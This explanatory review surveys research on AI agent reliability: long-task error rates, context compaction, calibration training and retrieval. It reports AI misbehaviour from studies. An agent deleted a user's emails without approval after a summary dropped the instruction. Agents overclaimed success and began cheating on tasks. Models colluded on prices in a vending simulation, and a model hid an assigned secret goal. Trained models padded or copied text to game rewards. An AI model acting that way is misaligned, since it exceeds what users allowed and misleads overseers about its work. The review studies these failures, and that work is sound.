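If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, catching half of its errors raises its success rate over 100 steps from 37 to 61 per cent, and catching nine in ten raises it to 90 per cent. Catching half also roughly doubles the length of task that the agent can finish at least half the time, from 68 steps to 138. A short test might not detect this improvement, because accuracy on a single step rises only from 99 to 99.5 per cent.

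*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats this model as a useful baseline but not an established law. It cites evidence that errors cluster. Coding agents show measurable warning signs before they fail, and one diagnostic study found that capable models often failed at a particular stage, after they had located the right code.

When errors cluster in certain runs, the average error rate per step is a poor guide to how often an agent will finish a long task. Suppose an agent makes no errors in four runs out of five, but in the fifth it misunderstands something and gets 5 per cent of its steps wrong. Its average error rate is 1 per cent per step, and it completes 80 per cent of 100-step tasks. If every step in every run had the same 1 per cent chance of error, it would complete only 37 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the agent with clustered errors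 would still complete 80 per cent of its tasks, rather than almost none.

### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods by having them run a simulated vending machine. Each part of the job is simple, so failures are more likely to come from the task's length than its difficulty. Performance often deteriorated over long runs, but not in the smooth way the simple model predicts. According to Chen, Wang and Qu, capable models made a profit in most runs, some of which exceeded 20 million tokens. But every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to when the model's context filled up, so a shortage of memory doesn't fully explain them.

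The second version of the test, also by Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the headline score is an average of five runs. This average can hide a meltdown. An agent that ends all five runs with $5,000 gets the same score as one that ends four runs with $6,250 and the fifth with nothing, although the second agent is a greater risk to a business owner.

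Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a version of the vending simulation with competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The models could email each other, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The sales figures can't show whether this was a deliberate tactic or the model lost track of its own proposal.

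### False beliefs and bad plans

An agent can fail because it believes something false, or because it makes a bad plan from true beliefs. The agent that bought two desks planned its spending sensibly, given its false belief that it had 30 days to return the first one. If it had known that the refund period was 14 days and still scheduled the return for day 24, the fault would have been in the plan. Reading the shop's returns page would have prevented the first kind of failure but not the second.

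Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, examined how often each happens. Their benchmark, HORIZON, steadily lengthens tasks that agents can do, for example by inserting extra steps or combining several tasks. They collected 3,132 attempts at tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, and a language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories. The main text names the agents' models as GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, though one figure labels them as older models, and either way they are well behind today's best.

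One category is the false assumption, in which an agent treats something as true without checking it. For example, an agent looking for the total number of reviews in an online shop opened a report that grouped them by product. The report showed "126 records found", and the agent answered 126, although each record was a product rather than a review. Another category is the planning error, in which an agent chooses the wrong steps or does them in the wrong order, such as deleting a backup before it has finished moving the data.

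False assumptions were rare wherever the paper gives a rate. On websites, they accounted for 1.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures and 5.4 per cent of Claude's. On databases, they accounted for 7.5 per cent of GPT-5-mini's failures (four of 53). Planning errors made up 64.9 per cent of all failures by GPT-5-mini and 46.5 per cent of all those by Claude.

These figures probably undercount false beliefs. An agent that doesn't notice a failed command also has a false belief, but HORIZON counts this in a separate category for environment problems, along with outside disturbances such as pop-ups. That category accounts for 32.5 per cent of Claude's failures. A bad plan can also rest on a false belief, and Wang, Bai and colleagues note that their categories can overlap.

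HORIZON's labels are particularly weak evidence about compounding. Its category for early mistakes that grow over later steps covers only 0.1 per cent of failures on operating systems and none elsewhere. The researchers labelled their worked examples by the cause closest to the point of failure, which tends to hide earlier causes. They also checked the judging model on 40 failures. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.84 against a human expert, while two experts scored only 0.61 against each other.

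With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93 per cent of the time on the shortest tasks, then 41, 26 and 7 per cent as the tasks grew longer. Under the simple model, a fall from 93 to 41 per cent would require a task almost 12 times as long, far more than an extra subtask or two would add. The agents had to write out the whole plan before the arms moved, so they couldn't see and fix mistakes along the way.

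### How an agent replaces its own history

Context compaction is the replacement of an agent's long history with a shorter summary from which it continues. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe how popular coding agents do it:

1. The context grows as the software adds the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of tool calls.
2. When the context nears the most text the model can accept, for instance at 95 per cent of that limit, the software asks a model to summarise the history.
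3. The summary replaces the history. The software often keeps the full transcript in storage, but the model no longer sees it.
4. The agent carries on from the summary.
5. When the context fills up again, the model summarises the old summary along with everything that has happened since.

Let Hₜ be the stretch of history before compaction number t, Mₜ the summary, and C the process that writes it. Then:

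Mₜ = C(Mₜ₋₁, Hₜ)

The events in H₁ can reach the second summary only through the first. If M₁ leaves out a fact, M₂ can't restore it unless the agent comes across it again. If M₁ contains an invented fact, M₂ can repeat it and still be faithful to its source. The agent has the same problem as a personal agent with a wrong note in its memory, because the record it would need to check is no longer in its context.

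Software could avoid this by summarising the full transcript afresh each time, but that is expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that turning 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13, at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. Writing the summary also takes about 26 minutes, so an agent that did this for every message would be unusable.

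The model also has to write its summary before it knows what the agent will need. Tirmazi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a known mathematical problem, in which one person sends a single message to another, who must then answer a question the sender hasn't seen. The smallest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is therefore the same size as the shortest message that does so.

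An extreme test of Anthropic's compaction service put 15,000 items in the context and told the service that the only questions after compaction would be whether a given item was on the list. The answers were little better than random guesses, and a control experiment confirmed that compaction had caused the loss. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, made far fewer errors at the same size. Few tasks depend on 15,000 arbitrary items, but an agent that needs to know which of 15,000 invoices it has paid should keep the list in a file.

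### "Don't act until I tell you to"

Losing an instruction can be worse than losing a fact. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her OpenClaw agent began rapidly deleting her emails even though she had told it to confirm before acting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it "don't act until I tell you to". After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise deletions.

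In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted it (37 per cent) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8 per cent). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so having the instruction in the context helped considerably but did not guarantee that the agent would follow it.

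The researchers call such instructions side constraints. Removing one doesn't change the task's goal, but it does change which ways of pursuing that goal are acceptable. Their benchmark, ConPACT, inserts 15 of these constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. A judging model then checks whether each constraint appears in the compacted context, so retention measures whether the context is unfaithful by leaving constraints out.

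On average, only 17 per cent of the constraints survived across very different methods and conditions. Keeping just the last five turns of a conversation preserved almost none of them, because the standard test places them in the user's first message. GPT-5.4-mini preserved between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the type of session. In tool-using sessions, the better methods retained about 90 per cent when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but much less at 100,000. Marking a constraint as important, repeating it or placing it near the end helped somewhat.

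The long chats were also artificial, since the researchers made each one by joining an average of 128 separate conversations. A summary might reasonably omit an instruction from the first conversation as no longer relevant, although the inserted text included the words "for the rest of this session". To test natural instructions, the researchers took 126 constraints from real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

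### Why benchmark scores hardly change

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that some agents can go through compaction many times without doing badly on long benchmarks, despite how much information it loses. They gave agents three kinds of long job: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding programs from their behaviour, and training small language models. They forced compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

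The timing of compaction did not measurably change the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which can both read about a million tokens. GPT-5.4 did not get worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the paper-reproduction task fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction happened early and often.

Yet the same summaries gradually lost the task's rules, even though the request for a summary explicitly called for constraints that should persist. The program-rebuilding task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

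Here, too, losses were not independent. About 36 per cent of the rules remained after ten compactions, whereas only about 3 per cent would have remained if every summary had kept each rule with the same 69 per cent probability as the first. One reason is that some models omitted far more rules than others. Of the three rules, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

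Salle and colleagues attribute the contrast between scores and rules to where the information is stored. The code is on disk, so after a compaction the agent can open its files and see how far it has got. The rules appeared only in the user's first message, so once a summary drops them, the agent cannot look them up. The score mostly measures the finished program, so it can stay the same while the rules disappear. But the lost rules do not explain why agents started to cheat in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

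They then examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them, far more than the 17 per cent in ConPACT. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts as a constraint. Over a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build, and summaries lost only 6.2 per cent of those, compared with 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. ConPACT excludes feature requirements because they belong to the goal of the task.

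About 64 per cent of the comparable instructions still survived in real sessions, well above ConPACT's average. The real sessions used Claude Code, while ConPACT mostly tested smaller open-weight models and simpler methods, and its inserted constraints often had little to do with the surrounding text. These differences may explain the gap, but the studies don't separate their effects. In these studies, summaries preserved instructions about what to build better than instructions about what to avoid. Even a 36 per cent chance of losing an instruction such as "don't touch the payments database" is too high for an agent working unattended.

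Saving the old context is not enough to fix this. An agent that doesn't know it has lost a rule has little reason to search the saved text for it. Salle and colleagues tried writing the full history to a file before each compaction and mentioning the file in the summary. This brought no clear improvement, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues had more success with a separate register of constraints. A small model copies any constraints from the user's messages into a list and adds the list to every compacted context. The register kept 90 to 95 per cent of the constraints. The researchers also gave a model questions with two options, one of which broke the constraint. The model chose the permitted option about 54 per cent of the time after ordinary compaction, not much better than chance, and 93 to 96 per cent of the time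 with the register.

### Removing what the summary added

Summaries also add new material. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) collected 29 summarization prompts from agent software and found that 21 include a request for decisions or next steps. The model that writes the summary therefore has to do some planning, and its plans appear beside the facts with nothing to distinguish them.

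Min and Chen checked whether each entry in 667 summaries from OpenClaw's compaction method had support in the tool results or the previous summary. Support was missing for only 3.4 per cent of exact details, such as names and numbers, but for 67.7 per cent of to-do items and 86.1 per cent of requests listed as awaiting an answer. These figures are upper bounds, because the judging model tended to reject supported entries.

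Of the 35 failed runs analysed, 29 failed when the agent carried out a specific entry in a summary. The tool results did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. In one run, the user wanted to reply to a friend with film titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became a plan to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including ones the friend hadn't asked for.

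Their remedy, source-judged compaction, adds a filter after the summary is written:

1. Software splits the summary into entries and retrieves the tool results that seem relevant to them.
2. A judging model called Jev estimates the probability that each entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary.
3. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest exactly as they were.
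4. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also becomes the starting point for the next one.

Min and Chen tested the filter on two sets of office and app tasks, running every task three times. In each cell below, the first figure is average accuracy and the second is the share of tasks that the agent completed in all three runs:

| Tasks and model | No compaction | Ordinary summary | Filtered summary |
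|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1% / 78.6% | 76.8% / 64.3% | 82.1% / 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.3% / 73.8% | 74.8% / 55.4% | 78.0% / 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1% / 75.8% | 78.9% / 68.4% | 80.0% / 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 82.1% / 72.6% | 84.2% / 74.7% | 83.2% / 76.8% |

The filter made agents more consistent in all four settings, by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, although accuracy fell by one point in the last. It cost less than $0.002 per task. But when the model that wrote the summary also judged it, agents were less consistent than with the unfiltered summary in three of the four settings.

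The filter removes unsupported entries, most of which are true. In a check of individual entries, 90.6 per cent of the unsupported ones were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent of the supported ones. The filter probably helps because many unsupported entries are loose paraphrases of the user's request. In one task, the user wanted a copy of a habit log "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation, and the agent deleted the line when it should have changed the answer to "no". After the filter removed that entry, the agent went back to the user's own words and completed the task correctly in all three runs.

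This works only while the user's words are still in the context, as they were throughout these tests. If a user adds "don't delete anything yet" halfway through a conversation, the instruction isn't in a tool result or, at first, in a previous summary, so the filter could delete it even if the summary had recorded it accurately. Min and Chen acknowledge that earlier user messages would have to count as sources in longer conversations, which they haven't tested. A register of the user's constraints would cover that gap if the filter didn't delete entries from it.

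### When the write-up overstates the result

The write-up at the end of a research project is also a summary of a long history, and most readers never see the experiments behind it. Suppose an agent spends a week looking for a faster way to train a language model and tests its best idea 20 times. One run is 3 per cent faster than usual, and the other 19 are no faster. After several compactions, the agent's summary mentions only the fast run, so its write-up reports a 3 per cent gain. That claim is faithful to the summary but not to the full log, where the other 19 runs suggest that the fast one was luck.

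With an accurate write-up, a laboratory would have known to try something else. If another agent starts from the overstated write-up, it may spend its own budget refining a method that doesn't work.

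## Can models be trained to claim only what they know or can support?

Developers can train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, to state how sure it is, or to leave doubtful claims out of a long answer. This training mostly changes how the model uses its knowledge and adds little to it. A trained model can therefore make far fewer false claims but also give fewer right answers.

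### Teaching a model to decline

The simplest method is to ask a model questions with known answers, then fine-tune it to answer the ones it got right and decline the ones it got wrong. R-Tuning popularised this method in 2023.

This requires a correct answer to every training question. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, use the model's own probabilities instead. If an answer has m tokens and the model gave token i the probability pᵢ, their signal is:

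s = (1/m) Σ log pᵢ

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores −0.51, the same as if both probabilities were 0.6. The researchers calculated the score s for every training question before any fine-tuning. For the questions with the lowest scores, they changed the target answer to "I'm not sure". For the rest, they kept the model's own answer, right or wrong.

They tried this on six open-weight models and tested them on 700 short factual questions about people and things that the training questions didn't cover. A model from a different family marked the answers. The middle three columns give the share of answers that were false, leaving out abstentions:

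| Model | Before training | Trained with correct answers | Trained with own probabilities | Questions still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

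Asaria and colleagues detected no difference between the two kinds of training on any model, though 700 questions are too few to rule out a small one. Both kinds reduced errors largely by making the models answer far fewer questions. Assuming Llama-3.1-8B answered every question before training, its wrong answers fell from 44.5 to about 6 per cent of all questions, and its right answers from 55.5 to about 32 per cent. Across the six models, the table implies that the label-free training removed 2.7 wrong answers for every right answer it removed.

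The paper gives a better ratio, about seven to one, which must come from a setting where the models declined less often. But at that setting, 36 per cent of all questions got a wrong answer that the model had rated as probable. The signal can't detect these errors, and the method keeps the model's own answer whenever s is high, so it trains the model to repeat them.

### Why honest confidence earns more

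A model that declines to answer whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold also withholds answers that some users would want. It could instead answer and state its confidence. Researchers usually teach this by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program or another model scores them. Training then adjusts the weights to make the better-scoring answers more likely.

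To discourage guessing, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misstated confidence from the usual score for a right answer. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is:

R = c − (q − c)²

If the model has a probability p of being right, its average reward is:

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q²

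This is highest when q equals p. For a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right:

| Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

An honest model earns p² on average, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other penalties lack this property. A logarithmic penalty, for example, would add ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) to the reward for a wrong one. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and says so would then earn −0.07 on average, but it could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero.

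Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of them. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 per cent). Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

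Much of this improvement disappeared on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 for the original model. A gap of 21 points is still too large for users to rely on the stated confidence. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty. This reduced the calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

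### Is calibration a separate skill?

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration is a separate skill, which a small model can learn without gaining knowledge. They wanted one model that would suit both users who tolerate errors and users who don't. At first they put a confidence threshold t in each prompt and set the penalty for errors by Kalai and colleagues' rule, t/(1 − t). The threshold had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model declined to answer too often even when t was zero and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

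They then had the model state a confidence and averaged the reward over every possible threshold. When all thresholds are equally likely, this gives the same formula that Damani and colleagues use. Each application can apply its own threshold afterwards, so a medical service could hide answers with a stated confidence below 95 per cent, while a quiz app could show every answer.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, they measured how much abstention improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. One version of the small model gained 0.806 on their logarithmic scale and GPT-5 gained 0.207, so the ratios grew by factors of about 2.2 and 1.2. GPT-5 had not received this training, and the researchers simply asked it to state its confidence.

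Abstention helped the small model more than GPT-5, but the small model remained less reliable. When it answered every problem, it got 38.5 per cent right, or 0.63 right answers for each wrong one. Abstention raised that ratio to about 1.4, and raised GPT-5's from 2.1 to 2.6.

Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, is better evidence for a separate skill. Another version of the small model scored 0.90, against 0.71 for GPT-5, although it solved far fewer problems. Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, on which it had no training. It scored 0.70 for discrimination there, up from 0.56 for the original model, though it answered only 5.8 per cent of the questions correctly.

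The model's calibration carried over less well. The paper's abstract describes its calibration error on SimpleQA as on a par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the detailed results, the error is 0.46, about the same as Gemini's 0.45 but worse than Grok's 0.31 and much worse than GPT-5's 0.10. A model that is right 6 per cent of the time with an error of 0.46 must average around 50 per cent confidence. Giving every answer a confidence of 6 per cent would have made its calibration almost perfect. Training on mathematics therefore taught the model something about which of its factual answers were more doubtful, but not how doubtful they were.

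### Training on the claims in a long answer

One confidence figure is of little use for a biography with 20 claims. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to list its claims with a confidence for each, and then to write the answer from the list. Their method, CURE, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on examples of such lists, with each confidence adjusted to fit evidence from a web search. Then use reinforcement learning to make the claims relevant and checkable.
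2. Show the model pairs of lists with the same claims but different confidences, and train it to prefer the one that fits the evidence better.
3. Reward each claim with z − 0.6, where z is 1 if the evidence supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. This step leaves the confidence figures out of the training.
4. When a user asks a question, drop the claims below a chosen confidence and write the answer from the rest.

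In the third step, a supported claim adds 0.4 to the score and an unsupported one subtracts 0.6, so including a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60 per cent chance of being supported. If the penalty were 1, a supported claim would add nothing, and no answer could score higher than one with no claims. Liu and Wang found that the model became too cautious at that setting and left out more of the facts a reader would want.

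They also tried training accuracy and confidence together, and about 95 per cent of the stated confidences ended up above 0.9. Once most claims are true, high confidence in all of them adds little error. If 85 per cent are true, a model that states 100 per cent confidence in every claim has an average squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.13 if it states 85 per cent for every claim.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the shares of supported claims were:

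| Test | CURE | Earlier reinforcement-learning method |
|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 84.4% | 77.1% |
| LongFact | 90.2% | 79.4% |
| Biography | 65.9% | 47.1% |

Part of the gap may come from how the methods were measured. Liu and Wang copied the earlier method's scores from the paper on that method. CURE also supplies its own list of claims to the grader, whereas the usual procedure extracts the claims from the finished answer.

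For comparison, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses a stricter reward that penalises an answer for any factual inconsistency. An answer with ten independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be correct, has only about a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the penalty, so this reward strongly encourages the model to write less.

### What happened when others repeated the training

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five published training methods and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. They then applied all five to the same 8-billion-parameter model. On a common set of tests, none of the resulting models was substantially more factual than the original.

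Their study shows several ways a reward can go wrong. One method, FAITH, learned from short reference answers and replied to requests for biographies with about one word. It had the highest precision on that test, but its biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims, compared with 12 from the original model. Another method, KnowRL, began refusing nearly everything when the researchers used its published learning rate or skipped an initial round of fine-tuning. A third, FLAME, made biographies more accurate, but a judging model rated its answers above those of a conventionally trained version only 37.7 per cent of the time. The FLAME paper had reported 51.2 per cent and concluded that improving accuracy did not reduce helpfulness.

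FactGRPO, the earlier method in Liu and Wang's comparison, rewards any supported claim, even one that doesn't address the request. Amatya and colleagues found such filler in 36 per cent of the biographies written by a model trained this way, and biographies with more filler got higher rewards. Other models that answered at length produced filler about as often, so the reward may not have caused the filler, but it didn't discourage it. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points, and checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered it by about 20. Both changes affected the scores more than the choice of training method did.

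These results don't prove that the methods would fail with full training. Amatya and colleagues gave FactGRPO a tenth of the training described in its paper, trained each method only once and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. CURE was not among the five methods they tested.

### Rewarding support from a document

Rewarding a model for a right answer can also reinforce invented facts in its reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a method that penalises unsupported sentences in the reasoning at the point where they occur. The researchers trained small models on 8,000 questions that require combining facts from several documents. The final answers were only 1.73 per cent more faithful than with the best alternative method. Training also shortened the reasoning, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote about an eighth as much as it did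 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, reward answers that become more probable when the model can see the evidence:

reward = log P(answer | question, evidence) − log P(answer | question)

Suppose a model gives "14 days" a probability of 0.1 from memory and 0.8 after reading a shop's returns page. The reward for that answer is ln(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1. If the probability of "30 days" falls from 0.6 to 0.15, the reward for that answer is about −1.4. This reward needs no separate checker, but it is close to zero for a fact the model already knew, even when the page confirms it, so Tan and colleagues combine it with a reward for correctness.

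When the reward is the share of sentences that a checker finds supported, a model can raise it by copying sentences from the document, which are always supported even if they don't help answer the question. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found that every earlier method it tested increased the reward, but two judging models didn't prefer any method's answers to the untrained model's. The researchers then gave credit only for supported sentences that the model had written itself. The judges rated the resulting answers above those from the earlier methods, but only level with the untrained model's.

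A faithful model should also decline when the document doesn't contain the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that answers it and one that doesn't, and penalises a model both for answering from the inadequate text and for declining when it has the adequate one. With the adequate text, even a wrong answer scores higher than declining. This discourages a model from declining needlessly, but also encourages it to guess when it can't interpret a badly formatted page.

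### Paying an agent for an honest account of failure

Reinforcement learning often gives an agent one reward for a whole task. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that this could favour false reports when graders don't fully check the work, since completing a hard task takes more effort than claiming to have completed it. If success earns 1 point and the grader catches four out of five false reports of success, giving those 0, a false report still earns 0.2 points on average, while an honest report of failure earns 0.

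Yang and colleagues propose scoring the work and the report separately. One agent in their study reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but at one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting import. Assuming the other six were in order, a developer could score three possible reports like this:

| Report | Task score | Report score |
|---|---|---|
| "I added the tooltip in all seven places." | 6/7 | 0 |
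| "I added it in six places. The chart button has only the import." | 6/7 | 1 |
| "I may have added some tooltips, so please check all seven." | 6/7 | 0.5 |

The task score stays the same because the code does. A false report therefore can't earn credit for work the agent didn't do, unlike in tasks where the score favours a forged result. The vague report scores lower than the accurate one because it leaves all the checking to the user. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect checker may learn to evade it. Nobody has yet shown that such scoring makes reports more faithful without reducing the work done.

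Researchers have had some success in training models to admit mistakes. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared in two training examples, one with a correct answer from the model and one with a false answer. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

Training on these 770 examples also led the model to admit something very different, a secret goal that the researchers had given it and told it to keep confidential. The original model always denied having one. After the training, its answers to a direct question identified almost perfectly whether it had such a goal, with an F-score of 0.98 compared with 0 before. However, someone had to ask, and the goal was written in the model's instructions, whereas an agent can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed. The method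 also trains the model to give wrong answers, which could make it less accurate.

Later training can undo such honesty by chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 1, 2, 3 and 4. They fine-tuned a small model to report failed attempts, which it did 68 per cent of the time. They then trained that model 20 times with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions.

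The 20 models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the puzzles, but admitted between 26 and 90 per cent of their failures. On average they admitted 63 per cent, close to the rate before training, so training had not consistently made the models conceal more failures. In another test, the researchers changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which alters tiny rounding errors. The share of failures admitted still ranged from 19 to 85 per cent.

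Rewarding admissions directly can help, but only while the model still makes some, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour that never appears. Feng and colleagues therefore tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. This roughly halved the standard deviation between runs, from 0.19 to 0.09, but made the small models worse at solving problems, by about eight percentage points on a second puzzle.

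In a model with 7 billion parameters, false claims of success fell from 27 to 14 per cent of failures, and the model solved 6.9 percentage points more of the test puzzles. But a program can check these puzzles exactly, so the researchers always knew which attempts had failed and where to apply the penalty. For a job such as sorting someone's inbox, a developer would first need a reliable way to tell which attempts had failed.

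## Does giving a model search and documents solve the problem?

Retrieval fetches documents or search results and places them in the model's context, which can supply facts the model never learned. This considerably reduces false and unsupported claims, but models still misread pages, repeat errors in them and attach citations to the wrong claims.

### From a question to a cited answer

When the customer asks how long she has to return her desk, a chatbot with a search tool typically works like this:

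1. The model decides whether to search.
2. It writes a query, such as the shop's name and "returns policy".
3. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages with short extracts.
4. Software places the extracts, or the full text of some pages, in the model's context.
5. The model writes an answer from that text and links its claims to the pages.

With these steps, the model has to find the right page and stay faithful to it, instead of recalling the refund period from training. This is usually easier because one page is enough to supply a fact that training text rarely or never mentioned, but any of the steps can fail.

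A model with a search tool can still write a link from memory. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) looked up dead links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 5 and 9 per cent of the links from four OpenAI models were dead and had no archived copy. This suggests that the models made up the addresses, though the researchers couldn't see whether the models had searched.

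In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links. For the 11 closed models, 4 to 19 per cent of citations failed a check of whether the linked page was on the same topic as the claim.

The pages a model finds can be outdated or false. In the test by Rao and colleagues, about 10 per cent of the links from OpenAI's deep research agent were dead. The archive had copies of roughly two-thirds of those pages, so the agent had probably relied on an outdated search index. An old page that still loads is more dangerous, because a reader who follows the link sees nothing wrong. Pages can also be false from the start, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading material leads research agents to false conclusions.

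In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave models 40 research questions and asked whether anyone had already studied each one. Each question came from a newly accepted paper, which the search excluded. In 43 cases, a model described an earlier paper as answering the question or differing in only one main part. An independent check found 34 of those descriptions wrong. When the models checked the same papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. They could evidently recognise most of these errors, but hadn't done so while writing the answer.

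*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) found that reports by MS-Agent, an open-source research system, sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the source documents. Readers can't open those notes, so they can't use them to check the reports' claims.

### The same models with and without search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compared two models with and without search on difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite sources. A judging model read the cited sources and counted a claim as hallucinated if the reference was wrong or didn't support it. For programming questions, it counted a whole answer as hallucinated if it contained an invented package or function.

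| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search | GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by over a quarter, but each model did slightly worse with search in one subject. The benefit for factuality is probably smaller than the table suggests, because a true claim with a wrong reference counts as hallucinated, and a model without search has to remember its references. Newer versions have since replaced both models.

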